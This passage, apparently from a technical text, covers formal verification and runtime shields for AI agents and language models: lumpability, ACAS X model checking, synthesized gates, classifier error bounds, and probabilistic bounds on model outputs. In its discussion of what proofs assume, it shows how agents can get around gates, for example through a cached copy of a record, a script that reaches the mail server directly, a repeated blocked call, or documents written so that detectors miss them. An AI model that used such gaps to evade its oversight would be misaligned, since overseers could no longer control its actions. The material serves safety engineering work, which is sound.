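To calculate probabilities, the simplified model must keep every step and also assign each one a probability. Merging is exact if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group, a condition called lumpability. The two states can still differ in which states they move to within a group. For example, suppose the record exists in two file formats, and the format affects neither the chance of approval nor the chance of a forbidden message. An engineer can then merge the states for the two formats, however often the agent switches between them.

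To see why the condition is sufficient, let p(B, C) be the probability of moving from any state in group B to group C. The probability that a run from a state in B₀ passes through B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ in turn is then p(B₀, B₁) × p(B₁, B₂) × … × p(Bₙ₋₁, Bₙ). For a single step, this is the definition of p. For a longer sequence, the run first moves to some state in B₁. By induction, the rest of the sequence has the same probability from every state in B₁, so only the total probability of moving to B₁ matters. Every sequence of groups therefore has the same probability in the merged chain as in the original. If states in the same group also have the same labels, every PCTL formula has the same truth value in both chains.

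If the condition fails, averaging the probabilities can give a badly wrong answer. In the earlier example, after reading the record, the agent had a 0.08 chance of obtaining approval and a 0.02 chance of sending a forbidden message at each step, which gave a total risk of 20%. Suppose these figures are averages over two kinds of run. In half of the runs, the owner is at work and the chance of approval is 0.16 per step. In the other half, the owner is away and approval never comes. The chance of a forbidden message is 0.02 per step in both.

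The merged chain is unchanged and still gives 20%. The true risk is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 11%, if the owner is at work. If the owner is away, it is 100%, because the agent keeps taking the same small risk until a violation occurs. The average is about 56%, nearly three times the merged chain's figure.

The merged chain can also overestimate the risk. Suppose the chance of approval is always 0.08, but the agent sends forbidden messages only in the half of the runs that have a deadline, with probability 0.04 per step. The merged chain again gives 20%. The true risk is 0.04 / 0.12, or about 33%, with a deadline and 0 without one, which averages about 17%.

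In both examples, the chance of the next step depends on facts that the merged state no longer contains. Models learned from recorded runs have the same problem. An engineer who cannot find an exact grouping can still compute safe bounds on the risk. The engineer replaces the averaged model with a Markov decision process, in which a policy chooses at every step which of the original states supplies the probabilities. The real system behaves like one of these policies, so its risk lies between the lowest and highest risk that any policy gives. The bounds are 11% and 100% for the absent owner, and 0% and 33% for the deadline. Bounds this wide suggest that the engineer should split the merged state.

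### A collision-avoidance system checked on a grid

The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing ACAS X to prevent collisions between aircraft. When another plane comes too close, the system advises the pilot to climb or descend. It is a runtime intervention, but it resembles a warning in a prompt more than a gate, because it acts only through the pilot, who may respond late or not at all.

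*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) applied probabilistic model checking to an early version of that system. The model covers the last 40 seconds before two planes pass each other. Its state contains the difference in height, the climbing rates of both planes, the latest advisory and whether the pilot is following it. The height difference and the two climbing rates are continuous, so the model uses a grid of values for them. With 21 values for each, it has about 4.8 million states.

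After one second of flight, a plane usually lies between grid points, so the model divides the probability among the surrounding points, giving more to the closer ones. This is not an over-approximation, an under-approximation or an exact merging of states, so no theorem transfers the results to continuous flight. The researchers instead compared several grids with a simulation that doesn't need a grid. Using the same advisory table each time, they calculated the chance that the planes would pass within 100 feet of each other vertically.

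| Model of flight | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Grid with 41 values for each quantity | 4.85 |
| Grid with 101 values for each climbing rate and 201 for height | 2.90 |
| Simulation without a grid, 38.8 million samples | 2.48 to 2.58 |

The coarser grid overstated the risk by almost a factor of two. The estimates fell as the grid became finer, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou stress that a coarse grid is not guaranteed to overestimate risk. Comparisons between designs can also change with the grid. A new advisory table beat the original on every measure on the coarser grid, but on the finer grid it issued more alerts, though it still led to fewer near-collisions. The researchers concluded that engineers should make the final comparison between designs in simulation.

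Other findings are too large for grid errors of this size to explain. Assuming that the pilot always follows advisories immediately lowered the highest chance of a near-collision from any starting state from 6.9 in 10,000 to 2.3 in 100 million. Almost all near-collisions in the model therefore involve a pilot who reacts late or ignores the advice. The model checker also found states in which ACAS X gives no advice although a near-collision is likely. The chance of reaching one was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

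Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, modelled the planes' motion without a grid. For each advisory, they worked out by hand a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near-collision, and proved the regions correct with a theorem prover. They then compared these regions with the advice that a later version of ACAS X gives at each of the 648.6 billion points in its table. About 2.3% of the points were outside the safe region for the advice given, although a safe alternative existed. In one case, advice not to climb put the plane on a collision course with the other aircraft. The researchers traced this to inaccurate timing estimates, which the developers then set out to improve.

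This analysis has errors in both directions. It assumes that the pilot follows each advisory forever, but ACAS X would often correct itself a few seconds later, so some of the 2.3% are false alarms. It also assumes that the other plane flies in a straight line at constant speed, so a point that passes the check may still be dangerous if that plane turns. The comparison also covers only the points in the table, but ACAS X interpolates between them and can choose an advisory that is not the best one at any neighbouring point.

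The assumption about the other plane is the more serious limitation because, like the office model without editing, it leaves out real behaviour. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer note in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses severely restricted the other plane's manoeuvres, which limits their guarantees in real encounters.

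## Checking a gate while assuming nothing about the network

Restricting the other plane's manoeuvres weakened the proofs about ACAS X. An engineer checking a gate can avoid this weakness by replacing the network in the model with a component that may output any action at any time. The office model has done this from the start, and Dantas and colleagues report that some verification systems for agents also treat the language model as a nondeterministic oracle.

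This component, the arbitrary agent, has a single state, with an arrow back to itself for each action on a fixed list. It simulates, in the sense of the preservation theorem, any real agent that can take only actions on that list. The simulation pairs every state of the real agent, including its transcript and activations, with the arbitrary agent's single state, which has an arrow for any action the real agent takes next.

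The pairing still works after we add the same gate and environment to both agents. The arbitrary agent can propose any action the real agent proposes, and the gate and environment can then respond in the same way. Every run of the real system therefore has a counterpart in the model with the same labels. If the model checker proves that the arbitrary agent, gate and environment together never violate a rule, no real agent behind that gate can violate it.

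The argument doesn't depend on the network's size, since the office product has at most 32 states whether the network has a million parameters or a trillion. The proof also still holds after retraining, after a switch to another company's model, and when a malicious document takes control of the agent, because the arbitrary agent in the proof can already do the worst that an attacker could make a real agent do.

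Modeling the network as an arbitrary agent, one that can take any action, is useless for checking a warning in the prompt or a steering vector. These interventions change only the probability that the network takes each action, and the arbitrary agent's actions have no probabilities.

### Computing a gate from the rule

So far, an engineer has written the gate and a model checker has tested it against the rule, but a computer can also derive the gate from the rule. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed this for hardware designs that are too complex for model checking, or that come from another company without source code. Its "generic shield" works for any such design, so engineers have to certify only the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents.

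The method treats the rule as a game between the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses how to respond. The system loses if the game reaches a state that breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can ensure it never loses, whatever the environment does.

To find the winning region, the algorithm starts with all states that don't break the rule. A state stays in the set only if at least one action keeps the system in the set however the environment responds. The algorithm repeats this test until the set stops changing. The result is a largest fixed point, as with EG. However, EG requires only one arrow from each state to stay in the set, whereas here all the arrows of at least one action must. The shield then allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

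For the office agent, the algorithm removes nothing after the first step, because "other work" is always safe. The resulting shield forbids only sending a message in state (1,0,0), just like the handwritten gate.

Other rules require the shield to plan ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out at all times. After each change, the valve has to keep its new setting for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the level may rise to 96, 98 and then 100, which breaks the rule. The algorithm discovers this by working backwards:

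- It removes the state in which the level is 98 and the valve must stay open for one more second, because the level may reach 100.
- It then removes the state in which the level is 96 and the valve must stay open for two more seconds, because this may lead to the state it has just removed.
- Opening the valve at 94 litres may now lead out of the set, so the shield forbids it. The state itself remains, because keeping the valve closed is safe.

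At 93 litres, the worst case is 99, so the shield lets the agent open the valve. The whole game has 602 states.

A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Either way, the shield's only inputs are the agent's actions and observations of the environment, so it needs no access to the network's weights or activations. A shield that replaces forbidden choices also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

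### What least interference means

A shield that forbids everything is safe, so designers also require minimum interference. Alshiekh and colleagues define this as forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety, and they prove that their construction meets this requirement. If their shield forbids an action, the environment can force a violation after that action through behaviour that the environment model allows. So in some environment consistent with everything observed so far, the action leads to a violation with a probability above zero, whatever the agent does next. Any shield that is safe in all environments covered by the model must therefore forbid the action too.

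The result depends on the environment model. If the real pipe never delivers more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, but a shield built for 2 litres per second still forbids it.

A shield that replaces an action must also choose the replacement. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a traffic light controller turns the lights green for both a highway and a farm road. The shield can turn one or both lights red, but it cannot determine which output the controller's designers intended. It therefore tracks all the permitted possibilities until later outputs rule some out. Their shields may deviate from the controller for at most k steps in a row. If the controller makes another error during this period, the shield switches to a mode that still enforces the rule but no longer limits the deviation.

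*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) proposes shields that minimise changes to the controller's actions over a chosen number of steps, rather than at each step. For an agent with tools, a count of changed steps is a crude measure, since replacing a payment matters more than replacing a search. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) measures how much autonomy the agent keeps. Its algorithm forbids one action at a time, choosing the one that gains the most safety for the autonomy lost, until the risk is within a set limit. It always finds a shield that meets the limit, though not necessarily the least restrictive one.

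### A verified program as a fallback

In a system with continuous quantities, a program cannot list all the states of the game. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) pairs the network with a much simpler program that can be verified. In one example, the network balances an upright pendulum. The software observes the network's choices and fits a short formula to them, in which the control action is −12.05 times the angle, minus 5.87 times the angular velocity.

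The software then looks for a function E of the pendulum's state that meets three conditions:

- E is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- E is at most 0 in every starting state.
- E never rises along a step when the program is in control.

The program therefore keeps the pendulum within the region where E is at most 0, and this region contains no unsafe state. If the software can't find such a function, it uses that failure to guide its search for a better program.

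Zhu and colleagues stress that this proof does not apply to the network, which may act differently from the program. At run time, a shield therefore predicts the next state. If E would stay at or below 0, the shield uses the network's action, and otherwise it uses the program's. In the pendulum simulations, the shield never had to replace the network's action. Across the systems they tested, it typically added a few percent to the running time.

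### What the proof assumes

With an arbitrary agent in the model, the proof needs no assumptions about how the network chooses. It still needs four about everything else:

- Every action passes through the gate.
- The environment model includes everything the real environment can do.
- The facts on which the gate bases its decisions are true.
- The gate's code behaves like the gate in the model.

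Opening the cached copy of the confidential record was a failure of the first kind because it bypassed the gate's log. Tools that run code make such failures more likely. A gate that examines calls to an email tool offers no protection if the agent can write a script that contacts the mail server directly.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends including only safety-relevant features in the environment model. For worst-case guarantees, the engineer can also replace probabilities with an adversary's choices. The game of Alshiekh and colleagues counts any behaviour outside the environment model as a win for the system, so the guarantee no longer holds once such behaviour occurs. An example is 3 litres flowing into the tank in one second when the model allows only a smaller inflow.

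### Labels from fallible classifiers

The office gate works only if it can identify confidential files. A fixed list of folders may be enough, but often a classifier has to classify the text. If the classifier's only errors are flagging harmless files, the safety proof still holds, because the gate just blocks more than it should. If the classifier can miss a confidential file, the model must include that error, and the model checker returns "read, send" as a counterexample. It is then more useful to calculate how likely a violation is.

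*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) shows why the gate shouldn't turn each probability into a yes or no. In its example, an agent may not send data to an outside service if the data depend on a message about a certain company. A classifier gives two earlier messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being about that company. With a threshold of 0.50 for each message, the gate treats both as harmless and lets the agent send the data.

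The chance that at least one message is about the company depends on how the two probabilities are correlated. If the messages are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If at most one of them can be about the company, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A gate that blocks calls with a total risk above 0.50 would stop this call in both cases. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the worst case, here 0.70, unless the engineer has specific information about how the facts are correlated.

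Assuming independence can also make the risk look far too small. Suppose a leak requires two detectors to miss the same file, and each misses 1% of confidential files. Both miss 1 confidential file in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 100 if they fail on the same files.

To find the exact worst case over n facts, the gate would have to check all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. It therefore uses an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs. The result can be higher than the true worst case but never lower, so the gate may block harmless calls.

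The error rates come from tests on labelled examples, with a margin for chance. For instance, if a detector makes no errors in 300 independent trials, its error rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. The method also assumes that attackers cannot cause the errors. This seriously restricts the method, because an attacker who can write documents the agent reads may word them so that the detector fails. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest giving the classifiers only trusted inputs or training them to resist manipulation, but they leave it to others to validate the assumption.

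### From the gate's model to its code

A gate in a model usually either allows or blocks each call, but real code can also crash. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a gate that raises an error lets the call through, to avoid blocking permitted calls by mistake. If an engineer adds this behavior to the office model, the model checker immediately finds a violation. A gate that blocks the call when it crashes preserves the safety property but may stall the agent.

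One way to narrow the gap is to generate the gate's code automatically from the verified model. Another is to prove the code itself correct. Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that companies rarely use verified code in production because it is still so expensive to write, but that language models can speed up the work. *VeriGuard* (2025) applies verified code generation to agent safety.

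According to Yao, recent benchmarks measure how well language models translate specifications into code with machine-checked proofs. A proof for a gate would have to show that the gate's verdicts match the specification.

### How much recent systems prove

Published gates for language models differ widely in what their designers have proved about them. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) comes closest to the original idea of a shield. In its simulation, a language model turns commands such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that set a four-legged robot's gait, speed and posture. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles and battery. A synthesis tool computes the shield in advance from rules in temporal logic, such as "never gallop on a steep slope", so the shield is correct for the model by construction.

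Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 scenarios of 1,000 steps for each way of controlling the robot. The shield reduced violations from 495 to zero when a person gave the commands, and from 560 to zero when a language model planned them. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step. In a separate test with odd or vague commands, it lowered the robot's average speed from 10.95 to 7.08 on a scale from 0 to 15. The absence of violations is weak evidence about real robots, because some of the shield's assumptions are also built into the simulator. For example, both limit how much the slope can change from one step to the next. The researchers have not yet tested the shield on a physical robot.

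*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to an agent's workflow before deployment and doesn't require a gate. It extracts the workflow graph automatically from the agent's software. The graph treats every branch as possible, whatever the language model would choose, which is the same kind of over-approximation as the arbitrary agent. In one workflow, the check found a missing human review that ten random test runs had not revealed.

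The researchers wrote the 18 workflows themselves and included known faults, so the finding that 55% failed a rule about human approval is less alarming than it sounds. The rule required only that a human step exist somewhere in the graph. The checks that took under a second for 5,000 nodes were simple structural ones on artificial graphs. The extraction also depends on labels. For one framework, the software recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name.

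Agent-C, the gate in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, uses a solver to check tool calls while the language model is still writing them. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one, up to a retry limit. It can go back and change a single argument if the model's token probabilities are available, but otherwise it has to request a new call. In simulated customer service, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

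The solver proves a statement about one call in one run, which is different from model checking the gate against every possible run. For rules such as "log in before opening an order", checking each call is often sufficient, because the agent can always avoid a violation by doing nothing. In the water tank, doing nothing can lead to an overflow, so a gate that checks only one step ahead may detect the danger too late.

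*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is closer to ordinary programming. Users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking for confirmation before a transfer to anyone outside the family. The paper tests the gate's verdicts but does not model check the gate. The rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and prevented all traffic violations in the driving scenarios tested. One available response asks a language model to examine its own plan, and a proof that assumes nothing about the agent would have to allow for any outcome of that examination.

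*NOMOS* (2026) describes gates that software compiles from written policies and verifies statically before use. In tests, the gates blocked every call that agents attempted with an attacker's data, including 122 under standard attacks and 61 under attacks adapted to the defence.

A gate can improve compliance in tests without guaranteeing it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks each proposed call, together with the calls before it, against rules in temporal logic. In one setting, the gate blocks a forbidden call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. This raised compliance in five of seven language models, and the models rarely repeated a blocked call. But an arbitrary agent can always repeat one, so a model checker would reject this gate in the office with the counterexample "read, send, send". In a stricter setting, repeated violations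 of the same rule end the run. This gave the worst results for four of the seven models, because they had no chance to recover. Both results come from tests, and the paper does not model check the gate.

### Why the abstraction cannot show that tasks get done

The arbitrary agent can do "other work" forever. A gate that only blocks actions cannot prevent this, so the model checker rejects every requirement that the agent eventually complete a task. A fairness assumption could exclude such runs, but it would be an assumption about the network.

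A shield can guarantee progress if it can take the necessary action itself. For example, the robot's shield can change the robot's speed, so it can enforce a rule that the robot eventually slows down after moving fast. A travel agent's gate cannot guarantee that the agent finishes if the only way to finish is to find and book a suitable flight, because the gate cannot do that itself.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds advice to the gate. Its software translates a company manual into temporal logic and computes a game from it, as for a shield. The game's solution marks which calls are unsafe and which bring the agent closer to meeting its remaining duties. In the paper's travel example, the gate blocks the call that ends the task until a booking has succeeded. This enforces the safety property "the agent never finishes without a booking" for any agent, under the usual assumptions.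 Whether the agent ever makes the booking still depends on the network. The guarantee also depends on the translation and the labels being correct, and language models produce both.

Gates can raise an agent's success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested four short programs as gates on simulated airline tasks. The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with new random seeds found nearly the same gain. They raised GPT-5.2's rate from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single experiment. The airline's tools carried out forbidden changes without an error message, and 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database wrong without any warning. The gates blocked such changes, which gave the agent a chance to try something else. This may explain why the results differ from those of the verifier tax study, where agents rarely recovered after a rejection. The gates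 added little in a shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes.

The researchers audited these gates' verdicts but did not model check the gates themselves. One gate produced almost the entire gain, and all 161 of its rejections were correct. Only 5% of another gate's rejections were correct. A safety proof that assumes nothing about the agent would not have revealed this fault, because blocking a permitted action never violates a safety property.

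Agent-C had a smaller effect on task completion. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The later conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports lower rates, with gains of about three percentage points for both models. These gains depend on how each network responds after a rejection, whereas the arbitrary agent may respond in any way.

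## Finite models computed from the network's own probabilities

The arbitrary agent has no probabilities, so a model checker can't use it to evaluate a warning in the prompt. An engineer who can read the network's output probabilities can build a Markov chain from them instead. However, a chain small enough to check covers only part of what the network can write, and that part usually shrinks as the text gets longer.

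### From tokens to a Markov chain

As in Zekri and colleagues' account of language models as Markov chains, each state is a text and each new token leads to a new state. Here the chain starts from a single prompt and every state keeps the whole text, so two different texts never lead to the same state and the chain is a tree with the prompt at its root. Because a tree has no loops, the model checker works back from the ends of the branches to the root in a single pass, without solving a system of equations.

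A complete tree would be far too large, so the engineer keeps only the likely tokens and assigns the combined probability of all the others to an end state called "rest".

Suppose the office agent has read the record, has no approval, and is about to write a two-token tool call. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| First token | Second token | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask (0.70) | owner (0.95) | request for approval | 0.665 |
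| send (0.20) | request (0.08) | request for approval | 0.016 |
| send (0.20) | message (0.90) | violation | 0.180 |
| any path with a cut token | | rest | 0.139 |

The rest state receives 0.10 at the first token, 0.70 × 0.05 after "ask" and 0.20 × 0.02 after "send", a total of 13.9% of the probability that is left unexamined. The chain gives an 18% chance of a violation.

### Two limits on the tokens

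Gross and colleagues' tool, LLMChecker, adds tokens at each step from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has added k tokens. These limits rely on the fact that networks often concentrate their probability on a few tokens. In a test on 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens of Google's Gemma models had a combined probability of over 90% on average. LLMChecker also scores each text, for example by counting gendered words or measuring its similarity to a protected text, so that PCTL formulas can refer to these scores.

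The chains can still be large. For Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the prompt "The player won because" with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five new tokens produced a chain with 255,085 states. Building it took 6.4 hours and checking it took another 7. The computed probability that the text would lean towards male words was 3.65%.

The chain may leave out most of what Mistral could write. If α sets the cutoff at every step, each step keeps at least 80% of the probability, so five steps keep at least 0.8⁵, or 33%. Up to 67% may therefore be missing, and the true figure could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%. If k sets the cutoff at some steps, even more may be missing.

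Loosening the limits gives some idea of how much they affect the result. For Gemma-2B and two new tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637, and the result rose from 0.4% to 0.5%. A stable result is reassuring, but the texts still excluded could differ from those included. The result also applies to only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete" or "contestant", the probability of male words changed considerably.

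### Bounds on the true probability

The rest state makes it possible to calculate how wrong the chain can be. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, prove that the true probability of a property lies in a known interval:

computed probability ≤ true probability ≤ computed probability + cut probability

The theorem covers properties of finished texts. The lower bound holds because every path in the chain is a text the network can produce, with its original probability. The upper bound holds because any text with the property is either in the chain in full, so the computed value already counts it, or leaves the chain at exactly one step, where its probability goes into the cut. In the worst case, every text that leaves the chain has the property, which adds the whole cut probability to the computed value.

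In the office example, the chance of a violation is therefore between 18% and 31.9%.

The proof requires the tool to leave the remaining probabilities unchanged. If the tool rescaled them to add up to 1, the violation's probability would become 0.180 / 0.861, or about 21%. This could be higher than the true value, so it would no longer be a lower bound.

Spieker and colleagues' tool can sometimes lower the upper bound on the probability of a valid answer, because it also stops following a text once the text breaks the output format's grammar in a way that no later token can repair. The probability of such a text doesn't count towards the bound.

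### Manufacturing plans

Spieker and colleagues tested the method on a small network that plans how to manufacture parts. The network takes one of 7,840 part descriptions and outputs a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. Its vocabulary has only 53 tokens. The network's developers had released eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the descriptions. Spieker's team built a chain for every test input of every version, 37,554 in all. They cut every token with a probability below 0.5%, every text with a total probability below 1 in 10,000, and every text unfinished after 20 tokens.

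| Share of data used for training | Test accuracy | Average probability of a valid, complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 to 0.991 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 to 1.000 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 to 1.000 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 to 1.000 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 to 1.000 |

The accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. They don't cover the other plans that the network might produce if the software picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. At 15% training data, accuracy is perfect, but 9.3% of the probability belongs to plans that the chain doesn't follow to the end and that may still be correct.

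The researchers also checked whether the network puts operations that shape the part first, then those that refine it, then those that finish its surface. The share of parts for which it follows this order with a probability of at least 90% was 25% for the version trained on 10% of the data, 97% at 30%, and 100% at 50% and above. These figures use lower bounds on the probability, so the true shares are at least this high. For the version trained on 10% of the data, parts missed the 90% mark only because the chains had cut too much. None of the plans that the chains followed to the end for this version had the wrong order.

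### Why a result of zero does not prove safety

The cautious figure is the lower bound for a desirable outcome, such as a plan in the right order, and the upper bound for a violation. Even if the computed probability of a violation is zero, the true probability can be as high as the cut probability. On average, misordered plans could account for up to 15.5% of the probability in the version trained on 10% of the data, and up to 2.6% in the version trained on 70%. If the specification allowed at most 5%, the second version would pass on average and the first would remain undecided.

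LLMChecker returned a probability of 0.0000 that Gemma-7B would produce male words after "The player won because". This doesn't prove that it never does.

A result above zero, however, is solid evidence. When LLMChecker gave Gemma-7B the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, it calculated a 33% probability that the next five tokens would closely match the original. The true probability is at least 33%, regardless of what the tool cut.

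The chain also contains the texts that cause a violation. Spieker and colleagues find the most likely one by giving each step the length −log p, where p is the step's probability. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path to a violation is the most probable one. For the version trained on 1% of the data, the most likely misordered plan for the input they examined begins with grinding, a finishing operation. This plan has a probability of 0.35%, and greedy decoding never produces it.

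Searching a tree can reveal violations that are too rare to find by sampling. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the network's activations to guess which branches are most likely to lead to a harmful answer. Even if the guesses are poor, the resulting lower bound on the risk is correct, because it adds up only the probabilities of harmful texts that the search has found. A lower bound can show that a network is unsafe but not that it is safe. In one experiment that limited each method to 1,000 tokens, sampling found no harmful answer and could only place the risk between 0 and about 5%, while the tree search proved that the risk was at least 6 in 10 million.

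### A larger vocabulary

Spieker and colleagues also tested a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. It has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. For 200 short prompts, the chains had 13,150 states on average. Building a chain took about eight minutes and checking it took 43 seconds.

A separate chemistry program determined whether each finished string described a possible molecule. For 181 prompts, the chain contained at least one finished string that was chemically invalid. Checking only the strings' format would have missed these errors.

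The chains left most of the probability unexamined. For the 90 prompts whose chains contained at least one valid molecule, complete strings together had an average probability of 24.8%, and valid molecules 8.4%. The theorem therefore places the true average probability of a valid molecule for these prompts between 8.4% and about 84%. For the other 110 prompts, the chains contained no valid molecules, but the network may still produce some.

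### Narrowing the interval

To reduce the cut probability, Spieker and colleagues adapted the refinement loop used for models that are too coarse. Each round ranks the cuts by how much probability they removed from the whole tree, extends the tree at the five largest, and checks it again. Five rounds lowered the median cut probability from 9.0% to 6.7% for the version trained on 15% of the data, and from 2.7% to 2.1% for the version trained on 70%. For the version trained on 1%, it fell only from 92.9% to 91.9%, because the probability is spread over a very large number of unlikely texts.

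*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always extends the most probable unfinished text. The paper proves that no other order reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the network. A tolerance of 0.001 means that no unexamined text has a probability above 0.001. To reach it, any method has to extend every unfinished text with a probability above 0.001. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so BEAVER's order extends these texts and no others.

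Their tool, BEAVER, can handle large networks because the size of the network affects how much computation each run takes but not the number of texts. The researchers tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, each designed to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10% and safe otherwise. For Llama-3.3-70B and answers of up to 32 tokens of program code, BEAVER proved that 155 prompts were risky and 25 were safe, and left 120 undecided.

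Narrowing the gap between the bounds takes many more runs of the network. On the same coding task with the smaller Qwen3-4B, a tolerance of 0.01 took 219 runs per prompt and left an average gap of 0.39. Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 took 6,126 runs, 28 times as many, and reduced the gap to 0.15.

### Interventions on decoding

Adding a warning to the prompt changes the root of the tree and every probability that follows. To measure the warning's effect, the engineer builds one tree with it and one without, then compares the two risk intervals. In the office example, the risk without a warning was between 18% and 31.9%. If the risk with the warning is between 6% and 15%, the warning provably helps for this prompt. If it is between 6% and 20%, the intervals overlap and the comparison doesn't show whether the warning helps.

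Other interventions act on decoding, the process by which software picks tokens from the network's probabilities. One is a cap on the sampling temperature T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, "ask" goes from 3.5 to 12.25 times as likely as "send". Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a greater chance.

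Spieker and colleagues tested five temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 on the planning network. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data, at least 97% of parts met the requirement on order at temperatures up to 1.0. The share dropped sharply at 1.3, so they report a safe range of up to 1.0. The method can't guarantee the order above 1.0, but this doesn't prove that higher temperatures are unsafe, because they also push more tokens below the tool's cutoff.

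Software can also exclude unlikely tokens altogether. This makes verification much easier, because a token that the system never uses can be left out of the tree without losing anything. Wadhwa and colleagues show the effect for Qwen3-4B on the coding task:

| Decoding | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average gap | Runs of the network per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, all tokens | 103 | 53 | 144 | 0.248 | 1,134 |
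| T = 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 | 0.042 | 531 |
| T = 0.7, at most 20 tokens, covering 80% of the probability | 102 | 189 | 9 | 0.011 | 305 |
| Greedy | 85 | 215 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The number of prompts proved risky hardly changes until decoding is greedy. Restricting the tokens mainly moves prompts from undecided to safe, and some of these may have been safe without the restriction. Each row applies only to a system with the same decoding settings.

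A filter draws N complete answers and returns one that passes a check. If a single sample passes with probability p, at least one of N independent samples passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.3 and ten samples, this is 97%. If the filter returns nothing when all samples fail, its output always obeys the rule, and the chain is needed only to calculate how often it returns an answer.

For the planning network trained on 1% of the data, ten samples at T = 0.5 almost always include a plan in the right order. At T = 1.0, ten samples include one for only 52% of parts on average. A plan in the right order can still be wrong, and software can't check this without the reference answer. Even a filter that always recognised the correct plan would succeed for only 56% of parts at T = 0.5, compared with 47% for greedy decoding.

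Even without a tree, a mask can guarantee that a model follows a rule. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that language models recommend software packages that don't exist. Attackers can register the invented names and fill the packages with malicious code. PackMonitor contains a finite automaton built from a list of 706,618 real package names. While the model writes a package name in an installation command, the automaton tracks what it has written so far, and the software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a listed name to zero.

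In tests on five models, the mask reduced the share of invented packages from between 3% and 8% to zero, and generation took 7% to 28% longer. As with a gate, the guarantee holds whatever probabilities the network computes. It covers only commands that the software recognises as installations, and a package on the list may still be malicious or unsuitable.

### Loss of coverage with length

Without such restrictions on decoding, small cuts add up. If the tool cuts 1% of the probability at every step, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, remains after 100 steps, and 63% is unexamined. To leave no more than 5% unexamined, it can cut only about 0.05% per step, so it has to keep more tokens each time and the tree grows faster. Even with three tokens per step, a complete tree has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ texts of 100 tokens.

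A minimum probability for whole texts keeps the tree small but limits its depth. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, the chain can contain at most 10,000 texts of any given length, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A text falls below the minimum after 88 tokens if each token has a probability of 0.9, and after 14 if each has a probability of 0.5. This depth limit helps explain why the chains for molecules left so much out.

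The method therefore suits short outputs, such as the name of the next tool. An agent's whole run can contain many thousands of tokens, as well as tool replies whose probabilities the network doesn't supply.

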